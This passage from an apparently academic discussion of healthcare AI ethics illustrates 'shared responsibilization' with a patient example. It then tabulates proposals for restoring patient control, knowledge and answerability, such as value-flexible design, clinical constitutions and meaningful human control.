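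Shared responsibilization would give the patient someone to turn to if she waited and then couldn't travel. The clinician could say, "I followed a list that ranks people by how much illness we can prevent. It didn't take into account that this might be your only chance. I'm sorry, and the clinic will pay for a car to take you to the hospital." The company would have to investigate the case and decide whether the program needed changing.

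She would then have an apology, practical help and an honest account of what the clinician did. She still wouldn't know why the list followed that rule unless the company had told the clinic. If people from her district had chosen the rule with the company, as Mussie recommends, one of them could explain it to her. She might disagree with the reason, but she would know what it was and who could change the rule.

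### The proposals compared

The table shows what each proposal could restore if people carried it out as intended.

| Proposal | Who acts, and when | Control | Knowledge | Answerability | Tried? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-flexible design, McDougall | Developer before sale; clinician and patient in the consultation | Yes, if the patient's goals fit the settings | Yes, for weights the tool displays | Partly | Ethical argument only |
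| Fixed threshold, Stanford HAI | Programmers, before use | No | No | No | The usual arrangement |
| Threshold set by the patient's values, Stanford HAI | Patient, in a survey before the examination | Yes for the patient, less for the doctor | Partly | Partly | Focus groups disliked leaving out the doctor |
| Probability shown to the doctor, Stanford HAI | Doctor and patient, after the result | Yes | Yes, about the risk of disease | Yes, if the doctor asks what the patient wants | Focus groups preferred it |
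| Guide to shared decision-making, Macri and Roberts | Clinician, before and during the consultation | Partly | Of the patient's values, not the tool's | Yes, for the final choice | Not yet |
| Clinical constitution, Williams and colleagues | Developers, professionals and patients before training; regulators before and after release | Little for individual patients | Yes, if the model follows it | Partly, for the developer | Fictional product only |
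| Shared responsibilization, *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* | Developers before and after errors; clinicians and hospitals when patients need an explanation or redress | Little | No, unless the developer supplies its reasons | Partly: an apology and redress | Theory only |
| Collective responsibility from Ubuntu, Ferlito and colleagues | Everyone involved, from design onwards | Partly, for the community | Partly | Weak unless someone is named | Theory only |
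| Continuing safety assurance, Habli and colleagues | Developers, safety engineers and hospitals, throughout use | Yes, over time | Yes, for whatever they monitor | Partly, for developers | Argued from a tool not yet in clinical use |
| Meaningful human control, Omeljančiuk and colleagues | Hospitals and professional bodies in advance; clinician in the consultation | Yes for the clinician | Partly | Yes, if the clinician notices the mismatch | Not yet |
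| Relational impact assessment and co-production, Mussie | Local people and developers from design onwards, with repeated assessments during use | Yes, for those who take part | Yes | Yes, if participants explain the rule they chose | Not yet |
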